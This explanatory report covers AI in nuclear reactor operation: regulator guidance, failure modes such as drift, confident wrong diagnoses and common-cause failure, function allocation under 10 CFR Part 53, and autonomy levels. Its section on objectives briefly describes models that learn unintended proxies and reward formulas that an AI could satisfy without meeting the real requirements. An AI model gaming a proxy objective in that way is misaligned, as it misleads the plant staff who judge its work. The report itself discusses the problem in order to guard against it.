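# AI failure and human-machine teaming in nuclear reactor operation: operators, licensing, concepts of operation and rules

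## What reactor operators do and how AI can fail beside them

A nuclear power plant makes steam with heat from splitting uranium atoms, and a small licensed crew in a control room runs the reactor around the clock. The crew reads instruments, responds to alarms, follows written procedures and shuts the reactor down when necessary. Utilities, software firms and national laboratories are now developing AI components for parts of this work. An AI component is a part of a plant system that has learned its behaviour from data, whereas an ordinary component follows rules that an engineer wrote. Engineers use the term human-machine teaming when people and a machine share a task and each relies on what the other does. If the AI component fails, the crew must notice, take over and answer for the result.

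In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the United Kingdom's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, much of which deals with engineering principles, software and data. One section of about three pages covers how far people trust the machine, how they are to be trained, and how control passes between them and the machine. According to its opening paragraph, an organisation may deploy an AI system with a clear objective and still find it hard to tell whether the system met that objective, and once a machine makes decisions, the human "may or may not be responsible" for its behaviour. Both points could have far-reaching effects on the licensing of reactor operators, on rulemaking, and on concepts of operation, the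 documents that set out how a plant will run, with which people and what automation. The regulators therefore want developers and plants to consider how AI failure affects human-machine teaming, especially as crews come to rely on AI-driven decisions and conversational assistants.

That opening paragraph contains no answers, and the rest of the section mostly lists matters to consider. The document has no legal force. Under its disclaimer, it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance, and any future rule would have to go through each agency's normal process. One agency's acceptance of an AI system also does not bind the other two. The paper still deserves attention because the agencies behind it would review an application, and they expect no agreed nuclear standards for AI in the near future.

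### A shift in the control room

A shift lasts twelve hours at many plants. Under the US staffing rule for existing plants, a site with one running reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators on each shift. The operators, who hold individual licences, manipulate the controls. Senior operators may also do this, and they direct the operators. A senior operator is always in the control room. Unlicensed staff outside the control room walk the buildings, take readings and turn valves by hand when control room staff ask.

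At the start of a shift, the outgoing crew tells the incoming crew what equipment is out of service, which alarms are lit and what work is under way. Hours of routine work usually follow, in which the operators log readings, compare instruments, test safety equipment and adjust the reactor with small movements of the control rods or small changes to the boron dissolved in the cooling water. Procedures cover nearly all of this work. One person reads a step aloud, and another repeats it, carries it out and reports back. An alarm sounds a tone and lights a labelled window on the panel or a line on a screen. Each alarm has a response sheet that lists the probable causes and what to check.

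Suppose a tube bursts in a steam generator of a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type. The steam generator is the heat exchanger in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water for the turbine. Reactor water escapes to the steam side, and pressure in the reactor circuit falls. Radiation alarms on the steam lines go off, along with many others, within minutes. When the pressure falls to a fixed limit, the reactor protection system automatically cuts the current to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods. The rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds.

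The crew's hardest work begins after the reactor shuts down. The fuel still gives off several per cent of its full-power heat, and the burst steam generator tube still leaks. A senior operator takes the crew through the emergency procedure while the operators confirm that the rods are in, the turbine has stopped and emergency power is available. Later steps use symptoms to identify the kind of accident and send the crew to the right procedure. For a burst tube, the crew must find the damaged steam generator, close it off and lower the reactor pressure until the leak stops. Choosing the wrong procedure delays this work while the tube keeps leaking.

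Help at that stage is appealing. An invented example is a "diagnosis aid", a control-room display that takes in the plant's signals, names the likely event and recommends a procedure. It does not move rods or valves. When thezscreen shows "steam generator tube rupture", the crew has to decide how much to trust that diagnosis.

### Automation and autonomy

The reactor protection system and the diagnosis aid are both automation in the broad sense of a device or system that partly or fully carries out a task a person might otherwise do. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC use a narrower sense when they contrast automation with autonomy. They define automation as acting on a specific task by rules set in advance, and their example is the protection system. Engineers calculate its limits long before the plant starts, and the system applies them without assessing the situation. In a common arrangement, four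 separate channels measure the pressure, and the reactor trips (shuts down automatically) when any two readings pass the limit.

In the same paper, autonomy is a set of capabilities that lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or foresaw before deployment. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers 2023 to 2027, instead defines a system as autonomous if training on data has determined both when it acts and what it does. The same system can therefore be classified differently under the two definitions. Suppose engineers train a neural network to decide when to trip the reactor, then freeze it, and use it only for accidents on the designers' list. It is autonomous under the NRC's earlier definition, since its trip point comes from data, but doubtful under the joint one, because it meets nothing unforeseen. Anyone who reads "autonomous" in a vendor's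 proposal has reason to ask which definition the vendor means.

The three regulators note that a system may be autonomous without AI, and that many AI systems only support human decisions. The diagnosis aid is one of these. It belongs at level 2 on the NRC's notional scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 4 (no human intervention). At level 2, algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. The 2024 paper charts AI systems by how significant a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has.

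A fixed rule makes it easier for the crew to recognize a failure. Every operator knows the pressure at which the reactor should trip. If the pressure passes that value and the control rods stay up, the operator knows something has failed and trips the reactor by hand. With a learned component, operators have no such fixed value to check against.

### Instruments that operators can check

Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment, and the three regulators observe that operators readily notice when a circuit is not working properly. Operators are trained to trust the meters, gauges and annunciators because these are reliable and predictable, and odd behaviour is usually easy to spot. One way to spot it is the channel check, in which an operator compares several instruments that measure the same thing. If three pressure channels read 155 bar and a fourth reads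 149 (illustrative figures), the fourth is suspect.

Conventional instruments have misled crews too. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a panel light suggested that it had closed. The light showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. But the wiring diagram showed this, so a person who knew the diagram could have worked out that the light did not confirm the valve had closed.

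Many AI systems offer nothing comparable. Regulators call them black boxes because they give the user little information about how an output came from the inputs. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in September 2025, states that the internal logic of deep neural networks becomes so obscure that engineers can validate them only by performance and other indirect means. A channel check does not help if the second channel is another copy of the same model, because the two copies will agree whether they are right or wrong.

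Engineers are not much better placed than the crew to judge an AI component's reliability. They can estimate how often a pump or relay will fail, but as of 2024, according to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, there was no method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and most AI systems were too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance. The regulators' remedy is to rely on the rest of the plant, for instance by having conventional equipment limit the AI component's output. This works well when the component sends a number to a valve, since a simple device can keep the number within safe bounds. It is harder to see how equipment could limit the output of a component that identifies which accident is occurring.

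### How an AI component fails

The failure that most people think of is a confident wrong output. For example, a steam generator tube bursts, but the diagnosis aid reports a leak inside the reactor building and recommends the procedure for that leak. One cause is that many such models end by turning raw scores into percentages, one for each event on a fixed list, and these always add up to 100, even when the actual event is not on the list. One of the listed events may then get 92% (an illustrative figure), and the screen looks just as it does when the model is right. The IAEA expects data-driven methods to perform worse as conditions move away from the training data, and warns of highly unexpected behaviour when inputs are unreasonable. Because serious accidents are rare, developers would have to train a diagnosis aid largely on simulated ones, and a real accident may well differ from the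 simulation.

An AI aid's failure to report an event is harder to notice than a failed display. A blank screen is obvious, and an operator can spot a frozen one by looking at the clock in the corner. But an aid that is running normally and misses an event looks the same as it does when nothing is wrong. Operators test an alarm panel by pressing a button that lights every window, but they have no such button to test whether a trained model would recognise a tube rupture today. A missed event also does more harm the more a crew depends on the aid, since people tend to stop monitoring a system that usually works.

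AI can also fail gradually, through drift. The 2024 paper distinguishes data drift, in which the training data no longer represent what the plant produces, from model drift, in which the model no longer faithfully represents the phenomena it was built on. Plants change all the time as deposits build up in the steam generators, a new pump runs a little differently, or refuelling brings in another fuel design. The regulators suggest automatic, continuous monitoring to detect drift. This is straightforward for a model that makes hourly predictions, because somebody can compare them with what happened. It is harder for the diagnosis aid, which may go for years without a real accident to diagnose. There is then almost no record of right and wrong diagnoses to monitor, so its accuracy in real accidents could decline without anyone noticing.

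Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but the new version may fit its new data too closely or pick up new biases, and earlier evidence of good performance can quickly become obsolete. A retrained aid might recognise small leaks better than before but confuse two accidents that the old version could distinguish. Operators who practised with the old version have learned when to be wary of it, perhaps without putting it into words, and that knowledge is out of date once the new software is installed.

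Several plants that use the same AI system may make the same error. Nuclear engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault disables several things that were supposed to back each other up, and the regulators see potential for this in AI systems that serve several reactor sites. Plants guard against ordinary faults with independent and differently designed equipment. If ten stations buy the same diagnosis aid, a gap in its training data affects all ten, and a crew that calls another station for a second opinion may get the same wrong diagnosis.

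AI used outside the control room can still cause problems for the crew. The three regulators give the example of a system that analyses turbine maintenance records to find work the plant could skip. If it recommends skipping too much, unnecessary turbine trips become more frequent, which leads to reactor trips and makes the protection system act more often than it should. The crew then has to deal with the consequences of a decision made in an office months earlier. This matters because most AI in nuclear plants is now used in offices.

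### What plants use in late 2026

In October 2026 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that nearly the entire US fleet of 94 reactors had the chance to integrate AI into its operations that year, and that most did so. The Slashdot news digest *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the passage. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the main product in the report, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) from the Californian company Atomic Canyon, is a tool for searching documents.

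World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that NIVA launched in August 2026 with two assistants. One answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches records of past plant events by meaning as well as by keyword. Several operators, including Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, tried the assistants for six months. A third assistant, for troubleshooting, is in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. Atomic Canyon, the vendor, says the launch moves AI in nuclear power into "everyday operational use", but the number of plants with access does not show how many people use the tool, or for what.

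The same company installed an earlier product at the Diablo Canyon plant in California in 2024. According to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM, the plant's owner, PG&E, wanted to cut the time for finding a document from hours to seconds. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that PG&E and Atomic Canyon agreed on limited uses for the foreseeable future, though neither ruled out a larger role. Atomic Canyon describes connections to a station's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records, but mentions none to plant controls. A search tool that returns an outdated procedure could still give an operator a wrong step to follow.

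Plants also use AI to sort defect reports. Staff write a condition report for any problem, from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe, and experienced people spend tens of hours reading the reports and ranking their urgency. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* puts the cost of this process at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and describes a tool from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, that automates much of it. The IAEA lists this as one of the few applications already in use at several plants. A silent failure here would be the AI giving a leaking pipe the same low priority as a broken chair.

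The use of AI for drafting is mostly still at the trial stage. In one trial, the US Department of Energy used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in a day. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a team normally needs four to six weeks to do this.

Some tools inform decisions about running the reactor core. Constellation and Southern Nuclear worked with the firm Blue Wave AI Labs on software that forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling-water reactor will come to its thermal limits. They received an IAEA prize for this work (Nuclear News, *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*, 2025). The IAEA describes a similar model that predicts how much moisture the steam will carry to the turbine, which planners use to design fuel reloads and schedule operations. Plants can compare both tools' forecasts with actual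 outcomes, which makes drift easier to catch.

Tools similar to the diagnosis aid exist, though in research. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory combined PRO-AID, a fault-diagnosis tool, with generative AI to explain its findings to operators in clear language, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. The IAEA cites another system for detecting faults early. Its developers ran it on a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a control room, where a human factors assessment of crew performance gave positive results. At ETRR-2, a research reactor in Egypt, researchers applied neural networks to the sensors of the core cooling system. The networks identify a faulty sensor and replace its reading with an estimate. This goes slightly further than document search, because someone looking at the display may be reading a model's inference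 instead of a measurement. In 2025, the IAEA judged that most proposed uses at power plants were still pilots.

A more ambitious project is PROMETHEUS, a partnership that INL and the chip maker Nvidia announced in February 2026. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) calls it a demonstration of "an autonomous nuclear reactor driven by AI". Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026) describes it as using AI to design, license, build and operate reactors "with human-in-the-loop workflows". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and they leave unclear how much a person would decide in the finished system. The partners want to halve both development times and operating costs. Staff account for a large share of operating costs, so a saving that large would probably also change the control room crew's work.

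## Deciding what the AI does and what people do

The published descriptions of PROMETHEUS do not specify how much a person would decide. A plant's engineers have to settle that before anyone can design screens, write procedures or train a crew. They first judge how much harm a failure could do and whether people could catch it in time. They then describe how the whole plant will run and assign each function to people, to automation or to the physics of the plant.

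The diagnosis aid reads 300 plant signals every second and compares them with a fixed list of 25 events (these numbers are illustrative). Its developers trained it on simulated accidents and then froze it, so it does not learn in service. When the signals match an event, the screen shows the event's name, a percentage and the plant's procedure for it. Operators may use the aid while the reactor is at power and in the first hours after a trip, but not during refuelling. The aid is not connected to the rods, pumps or valves, and the reactor protection system works without it.

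### The regulators' chart

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC chart AI systems by the significance of a failure (vertical axis) and autonomy (horizontal axis), and divide the chart into four regions. Autonomy ranges from AI that assists a human decision to AI that makes the decision itself, with a person supervising or hardly involved.

In region one, a failure has little or no effect on safety and people still make the decisions. Most document search tools belong here, and developers may have more freedom in how they deploy them. In region two, a failure also has little or no effect on safety, but the AI works with less human involvement, like a program that adjusts an office building's ventilation by itself. People have less time to correct a fault, so the plant has to keep the model up to date and control changes to it. Failures in this lower half of the chart can still cause harm, as in the regulators'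 turbine maintenance example.

Region three contains systems whose failure could seriously affect safety but whose output people can verify before acting on it. The regulators' examples are systems that help to design or maintain safety equipment. If an AI proposes a pipe support, an engineer can spend a week recalculating it. An undetected error could still cause serious harm, so the plant needs a robust way of checking. In region four, which the regulators illustrate with AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, the consequences are just as serious, but people may be unable to check the output within a reasonable time. Either the AI has to work properly, or sturdier equipment has to keep the plant safe when it does not.

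The difference between region three and region four is therefore whether people have time to check. The diagnosis aid only recommends, but a wrong recommendation could send the crew to the wrong procedure, so it seems to belong in region three, provided the crew can check it in time. Suppose checking a diagnosis against the radiation monitors and the steam generator levels takes four minutes (an illustrative figure). The crew can check if it has ten minutes before it must commit to a procedure, but if it has only two, it will act on the recommendation unchecked, and the aid is effectively in region four even though it operates no equipment. Placing the aid therefore requires timing a crew as well as examining the software.

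The chart does not quantify the risk, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about a borderline system. When a system falls near region four, reviewers also have reason to ask whether the plant needs AI at all, because the three regulators want the technology to be as simple as the task allows. For example, a fixed rule could light an alarm window whenever steam-line radiation is high and reactor pressure is falling. This rule would catch many tube ruptures, and operators could memorise it. The argument for the diagnosis aid therefore depends on the events the rule would miss.

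### Writing the concept of operations

In the United States, a company that wants to operate a new reactor under 10 CFR Part 53, the licensing rules finalized in March 2026, must provide a concept of operations. The requirement is in section 53.730 (eCFR, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*), which does not mention AI but covers any division of work between staff and automation.

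Paragraph (a) requires the plant's design to reflect state-of-the-art human factors engineering, which means designing equipment and tasks around what people can reliably do. This applies wherever people perform or support safety and emergency functions, including outside the control room. Paragraph (b) lists what the displays must provide, including the readings that define the plant's safety status and a warning when one of them approaches a limit. Operators must also have a direct indication of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed, which the panel light at Three Mile Island did not provide. A model's estimate of a valve's position would presumably not count as direct.

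Paragraph (c) lists seven topics for the concept of operations. Suppose a company applies to build a pressurised-water reactor with the diagnosis aid in its control room. Its entries on the aid might read as follows.

1. Plant goals: the reactor makes electricity safely, and the aid helps the crew reach the right procedure sooner. (How anyone will tell whether it succeeds needs a separate statement.)
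2. Roles and responsibilities of staff and automation: the aid names an event and recommends a procedure. The senior operator chooses the procedure. The protection system trips the reactor whatever the aid displays.
3. Staffing, qualifications and training: every shift has enough qualified people to diagnose an accident with the aid switched off.
4. Normal operations: the aid runs continuously, and one named operator looks at it during each round of instrument readings.
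5. Off-normal conditions and emergencies: the crew makes its own diagnosis and then looks at the aid. If the two differ, the crew goes back to the instruments.
6. Maintenance and modifications: technicians tell the control room before they disconnect a sensor that feeds the aid. Nobody installs a retrained version until the operators have practised with it.
7. Tests, inspections and surveillances: operators put the aid in test mode before they send a false signal through a pressure channel, because it might otherwise report an accident.

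The fifth entry is likely to cause the most argument. If a crew makes its own diagnosis before looking at the aid, it can use the aid as a second opinion but saves little time. Looking at the aid first may save minutes, but the crew's diagnosis is then no longer independent.

The three regulators recommend a similar description for any AI component, which they call its intended use. It would cover the AI's capability, the functions it takes over, how people interact with it and whether they can intervene. It would also cover new roles that exist only because of the AI, which are easy to forget because no existing job description includes them. For the diagnosis aid, someone has to collect its diagnoses after every reactor trip and compare them with what engineers later found.

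### Why the NRC kept the requirement

In comments on the draft of Part 53, Hybrid Power Technologies asked the NRC to remove paragraphs (c) and (d) of the section, and later wanted the whole section deleted. It objected that the older rules in Part 50 contain no such requirements and that the new ones are open-ended, with no discernible acceptance criteria. The NRC (2026) kept both paragraphs.

Its most concrete argument is in response to the company's related request to move paragraphs (a) and (b) elsewhere and limit them to the interface between operator and machine. Some designers are considering combining the operator's job with other jobs on the site, so the operator may be out in the plant when something goes wrong. A reviewer who looked only at the alarm display could approve its colours and tones without knowing that the operator might be too far away to hear the alarm.

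On paragraph (c), the NRC replied that Part 50 assumes a single concept of operations. Existing plants run in similar, well-known ways, so NRC staff can make reasonable assumptions about what operators do. Part 53 lets each company choose a concept that suits its design, so the company has to tell the NRC what it chose. The NRC calls the document "foundational" to the review of operator licensing, staffing and human factors. The argument for paragraph (d) is similar. Part 53 lets the company propose how many licensed operators each shift needs, a number that Part 50 prescribes, and reviewers cannot judge the proposal without knowing what the operators have to do.

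The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US industry, also warned that if the rule fixed the elements of human factors engineering, plants could not keep up with the state of the art until the NRC changed the rule. The NRC answered that it had moved only small portions of the process from guidance into the rule, because new designs involve unfamiliar operator roles and approaches to automation.

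The complaint about acceptance criteria has some merit. Paragraph (c) calls for "sufficient scope and detail", which doesn't tell an applicant how much to write about a neural network. The NRC answers that a rule for every type of reactor cannot contain criteria for particular designs, and that its reviewers have guidance to cover what the rule leaves out. But the alarm argument is sound, and it applies directly to the diagnosis aid. An operator inspecting a pump in another building cannot see a recommendation on a control room screen. Sending it to a tablet would let the operator read it, but not check it against the instrument panel.

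### Allocating the functions

Paragraph (d) requires two analyses. The functional requirements analysis explains how the plant satisfies its safety functions, such as controlling the chain reaction and removing heat from the core. The function allocation describes how each safety function is assigned to human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features or inherent characteristics. An emergency pump is an active feature because it needs power, while a tank that drains into the reactor by gravity is passive. An example of an inherent characteristic is fuel in which the chain reaction slows as the temperature rises.

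Designers can take the method from NUREG-0711, a 2012 guide the NRC wrote for its own reviewers. They start with the goal of safety and work down through functions, processes and systems to single components. For example, removing heat from the reactor is a function. One process that achieves it is "feed and bleed", in which pumps force cold water in while hot water leaves through a relief valve. The pressure relief system is at the next level down, and the valve is one of its components. For each high-level function, designers record which conditions show that the plant needs it, and which readings show that it is available, running, achieving its purpose and ready to stop.

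They then choose one of the guide's five levels of automation, which range from manual control to full automation. In shared operation, automation does some parts of a function and people do the rest. In operation by consent, automation takes over when people direct it to, and they supervise it closely. In operation by exception, automation runs on its own except in predefined situations that call for a person. Designers should probably automate an action needed within seconds of a pump trip, for example, because operators are unlikely to recognise the trip and respond that fast.

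British inspectors use a more specific figure of 30 minutes. ONR's *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023) repeats the principle that safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that develop in less than 30 minutes, and that no one should then need to intervene. A British plant would therefore struggle to justify the diagnosis aid on the grounds that it helps the crew respond in time to a ten-minute fault. The principle should also give the crew more time to check what the aid recommends, which keeps the aid further from region four.

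An allocation can satisfy the wording of paragraph (d) and still leave the AI out, because diagnosis is a mental step within a human action rather than a safety function like heat removal. A designer who allocates only safety functions would write "human action" beside the task of closing off the damaged steam generator, and would not record that a model had identified the accident for the operator. The designer can avoid this omission by using the ONR guide, which divides work into four steps that automation can replace: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. The diagnosis aid takes over part of the analysis and part of the decision, but none of the action.

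### Why automation creates work for people

When designers give a function to a machine, they also give somebody the job of watching it. Under NUREG-0711, designers allocating functions must consider people's responsibility to monitor automatic functions, detect failures and take manual control when necessary. The three regulators consider this particularly important for AI, because nobody yet knows how to reliably identify its limits and faults.

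Checking a conventional controller can be as simple as comparing one reading with one number. To check a diagnosis of "steam generator tube rupture", an operator has to work out from the radiation, pressure and level readings what kind of accident is happening, which is the same work the aid was supposed to take over. The ONR guide warns that the work automation leaves to people may be harder than the work the machine does, and may even make the whole system less reliable.

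This is one reason designers cannot simply give each function to whoever is better at it. According to ONR, lists of what humans and machines each do best were enough when automation was simple, but they no longer are, because people and machines often share a function. A model may identify accidents on a simulator better than the average operator. But if operators stop diagnosing for themselves and an accident occurs that is not on the model's list of 25, the crew may do worse than one that never had the model. Designers therefore need to compare a crew that has the model, including when the model fails, with a crew that doesn't.

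ONR wants plants to consider how automation could affect operators before they automate. Operators may lose track of what the plant is doing, grow bored and tired, or take more risks because they believe the machine will always intervene. After a failure, they have to work out how far the machine had got, what still works and what to do next. Functions can also conflict. For example, an automatic door lock that protects a vital area from intruders may also keep out an operator who urgently needs to reach a valve inside. Engineers who assess the lock and the valve separately would probably miss this conflict.

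Plants should set their criteria before they allocate any function, so that nobody chooses criteria later to justify a decision already made. ONR lists several sources of bias, some of which resemble arguments used to sell AI products. A plant may automate a function because the technology makes it possible or because a commercial product includes the feature. It may also choose an option because it costs least over the plant's life. The opposite error is to assume that an operator can do a task because the technology cannot. Suppliers who cannot prove that a model is reliable may be tempted to make this assumption and propose that the operator check its output.

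Finally, the designers have to consider all the tasks assigned to people together. NUREG-0711 notes that each assignment may be justified on its own while the combination is not. For example, if checking the diagnosis aid takes two minutes (an illustrative figure) and the same operator has to confirm during that time that the rods are in and emergency power is available, one of the tasks has to wait.

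According to the guide, the allocation should be kept current until the plant is decommissioned so that engineers can consult it before each modification. Retraining the diagnosis aid would be a clear reason to consult it, because a new version may need checking in different places. Some designs let the division of work change while the plant is running, which engineers call adaptive automation. The NRC found in its research that designers have relatively few guidelines for allocating functions in such systems.

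### The diagnosis aid as adviser and as controller

The table applies these ideas to a burst steam generator tube, using two invented versions of the aid. The adviser is the display defined above. The controller is the same model connected to pumps and valves, so that it can carry out the procedure it has chosen.

| Function | Adviser: what the aid does | Adviser: what is left to the crew | Controller: what the aid does | Controller: what is left to the crew |
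|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reports that the signals match a listed event | Watch alarms and instruments as before, including for events the aid misses | Detects the event and begins a response | Notice missed events and responses that began without cause |
| Diagnose | Names the event and gives a percentage | Make an independent diagnosis and compare | Names the event and proceeds on that basis | Check the diagnosis while the response is under way |
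| Choose the procedure | Recommends one | Choose it; the senior operator decides | Selects one | Find out which one it selected, and veto it if wrong |
| Act | Nothing | Carry out every step | Operates pumps and valves | Stop it and continue by hand from the step it has reached |
| Verify | Updates its diagnosis as readings change | Confirm on the instruments that the leak is stopping | Checks that each step had the expected effect | Confirm the same on instruments that do not depend on the model |

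The controller replaces the crew's manual steps with supervision, much of which they must do faster than before. It falls clearly in region four because it is already moving valves while the operators are still reading the radiation monitors, whereas a wrong diagnosis from the adviser has no effect until a person acts on it.

In either version, people can still shut down the reactor, because Section 53.730(b) requires the design to let licensed operators start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are. But the aid works mostly after the reactor has shut down. Pressing the shutdown button again would not reopen a valve that the controller had wrongly closed, so the crew needs another way to interrupt the controller.

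A compromise would be operation by consent, in which the aid would prepare the steps and the senior operator would press a button before it carried them out. The senior operator would formally remain in charge, but this approval protects the plant only if they have the time and the instruments to disagree. Pressing the button also takes far less effort than making a diagnosis.

### Four levels of autonomy

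The adviser and the controller are two points on a longer scale. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the British consultancy Adelard that ONR commissioned and published, describes four levels: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy.

At the information level, the AI presents data and leaves the interpretation to the operator. A diagnosis aid at this level might retrieve the trends in steam-line radiation without naming an accident. It can still give wrong data or leave data out, and omissions are much harder to notice. Operators normally have other sources to check it against, but Adelard doubts that they will always have the time and knowledge to do so, especially since a plant may buy the AI to work faster or to employ less skilled people.

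At the advice level, the AI suggests an action and a person must actively accept it. The diagnosis aid belongs at this level. An operator can usually verify information elsewhere, but finding out why a model gave particular advice is much harder. People may rely on the AI too much because it did well on easy cases, or ignore it because of false alarms. An on-screen explanation would help only if it were correct and the operator could understand it, and Adelard does not think current "explainable" AI meets this condition.

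An AI with limited control can take simple actions without authorisation, such as moving one actuator or changing one setting up to a predetermined limit. An operator keeps some oversight and can intervene. Engineers may be able to list the ways such a component can fail (for example, a flow rate can only be too high or too low), but they cannot predict when it will fail. Slight noise in the inputs may also make the output oscillate.

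A fully autonomous system plans sequences of actions that affect several interdependent systems. Its developers can specify only goals to reach and states to avoid, and they may overlook a rare case where the right behaviour would be obvious to a person. Since nobody can list every safe sequence in advance, a monitor can only react after the plant has entered an unsafe state. Adelard expects such systems to be limited to uses where every possible behaviour can be shown to be safe, for example a robot in an enclosed space.

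The scale measures how much the AI may do by itself, which is not quite the same as how hard the AI is to make safe. Adelard says that the problems of the lower levels normally persist at the higher ones. But a modest controller for one valve may be easier to justify than a display that tells operators which accident is happening, because conventional equipment can limit a valve's movement more easily than it can limit a diagnosis.

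The controller version of the diagnosis aid would count as fully autonomous, because managing a tube rupture involves several systems that affect one another. Adelard recommends that developers of safety assurance methods work on the levels up to limited control before full autonomy. By that standard, a plant that wants help with diagnosis today should consider only the adviser, and should count checking it as part of the crew's job.

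## Stating the AI's objective so that success can be judged

Suppose the plant installs the adviser version of the diagnosis aid and gives the crew time to check it. Five years later, a manager asks whether the aid has worked. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that this may be difficult to determine even for an AI system deployed with a clear objective. They do not explain why, but several causes are easy to identify, and a plant can reduce most of them by writing the objective carefully before installation.

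An unclear objective makes the problem worse. In the regulators' example of a control room AI, the purpose is "to aid reactor operator decision-making". This describes the product fairly but gives no basis for judging it. The vendor could cite faster decisions as evidence of success, while the operators could cite many wrong diagnoses as evidence of failure. Human factors specialists also need a more definite objective because, according to Adelard, methods such as task analysis rely heavily on clear success and failure criteria for each task.

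### Cutting turbine maintenance

An AI system can meet a clear objective and still make the plant worse, as the regulators' turbine example shows. Suppose a plant spends 10,000 hours a year on turbine maintenance and wants to cut this by 20% (illustrative figures). The AI searches the maintenance records for tasks that rarely uncover a fault and recommends dropping them. Hours fall to 8,000, which meets the objective.

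But some of those tasks rarely uncovered a fault because technicians kept replacing parts before they failed. Without this work, unnecessary turbine and reactor trips become more frequent. The three regulators say a key safety principle is that plants should not put undue stress on reactor protection systems. They add that existing engineering practices may not highlight this kind of indirect effect.

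The maintenance hours were a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for an aim that is harder to measure. The real aim was presumably to run the turbine more cheaply without making the plant less reliable or less safe. A better objective would be to cut as many hours as possible while keeping unplanned turbine trips at or below their average for the past ten years. An engineer would also have to approve dropping any task that protects against a trip. Since trips are infrequent, technicians should record the wear they find at each remaining inspection, which may reveal a problem years before the number of trips does.

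A learned component can also learn a proxy that nobody specified. Adelard gives the example of a model that should detect abnormalities in X-ray images but learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive cases. It would do well on new images from that hospital. Similarly, if every simulated tube rupture in the diagnosis aid's training data began at full power, the aid might learn to associate ruptures with full power and miss one at half power.

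Developers who train a model by rewarding it for good results have to turn the objective into a formula for the reward. Adelard expects them to show that the formula correctly represents the requirements, so that a model earns the highest reward only by meeting all of them. A formula that rewarded a maintenance model for each hour saved but had no penalty for a turbine trip would fail this test.

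### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Control rooms contained misleading proxies long before AI. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's relief valve had already stuck open about a year before the 1979 accident, and the plant got its indicator light only after that incident. The light was part of the response to that failure, but it later concealed the same failure because it displayed the command to close rather than the valve's position. The command matches the position whenever the valve works, so the light would have seemed reliable in everyday use. They differ when the valve sticks, which is when operators most need the light.

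The operators had other evidence, but it was hard to use. The pipe downstream of the valve heats up when hot water or steam escapes through the valve, and a plant procedure required the crew to close a backup valve if the pipe exceeded 130°F. The pipe had been well above that for weeks with the backup valve still open, so on the day of the accident a hot pipe was probably too familiar to stand out. More than 100 alarms also went off early on, and the crew couldn't suppress the unimportant ones. The plant lost cooling water through the valve for over two hours.

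Relying on a second proxy, the water level in the pressurizer, did more damage. The pressurizer is the tank that controls pressure in the reactor circuit, and operators had learned to keep its level at a set value. The level is normally a reasonable guide to how much water the circuit holds, but with the valve at the top of the tank stuck open, it could rise while the core was losing water. The operators feared that the circuit would fill completely, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had not cut the supply.

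The NRC's *Task II.D* records that, after the accident, the agency called on all operating plants and applicants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. The older licensing rules in Part 50 include this requirement, which the NRC's *References and Guidance* lists as "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position". The requirement in Part 53 is broader. Under section 53.730(b)(3) in the eCFR, operators need direct indication of any status that relates to equipment's ability to perform its safety function. The status of the cooling systems is one example.

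The rule applies to displays of plant equipment and does not mention how to judge an AI component. But plant staff can apply the same reasoning to their success measures by asking whether a measure would change if the outcome they care about got worse. If half of the diagnosis aid's diagnoses were wrong, crews that relied on it would reach the right procedure in a smaller share of simulated tube ruptures, but the number of times operators opened its screen would stay the same.

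### Why a good outcome proves little

Suppose a steam generator tube bursts, the aid identifies the event correctly and the crew stops the leak before the steam generator overfills. The aid may have helped, but the outcome alone doesn't show that. The protection system dropped the control rods, the emergency pumps kept the core covered, and the senior operator may have recognised the rupture from the radiation alarms before anyone looked at the aid. Good results from the rest of the plant can also hide a bad component. If the operators at Three Mile Island had left the emergency water running, the misleading indicator light would have done far less harm, and the plant might have kept using it.

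With enough events, engineers could separate these influences, but serious events are rare. Many plants will never have a tube rupture, and even turbine trips are infrequent. Suppose, for illustration, that the maintenance cuts double the average rate of turbine trips from one every two years to one a year. If trips occur at random, there is a 41% chance that the plant will have no more than one in the first two years. Managers could then report in good faith that the cuts had not affected reliability.

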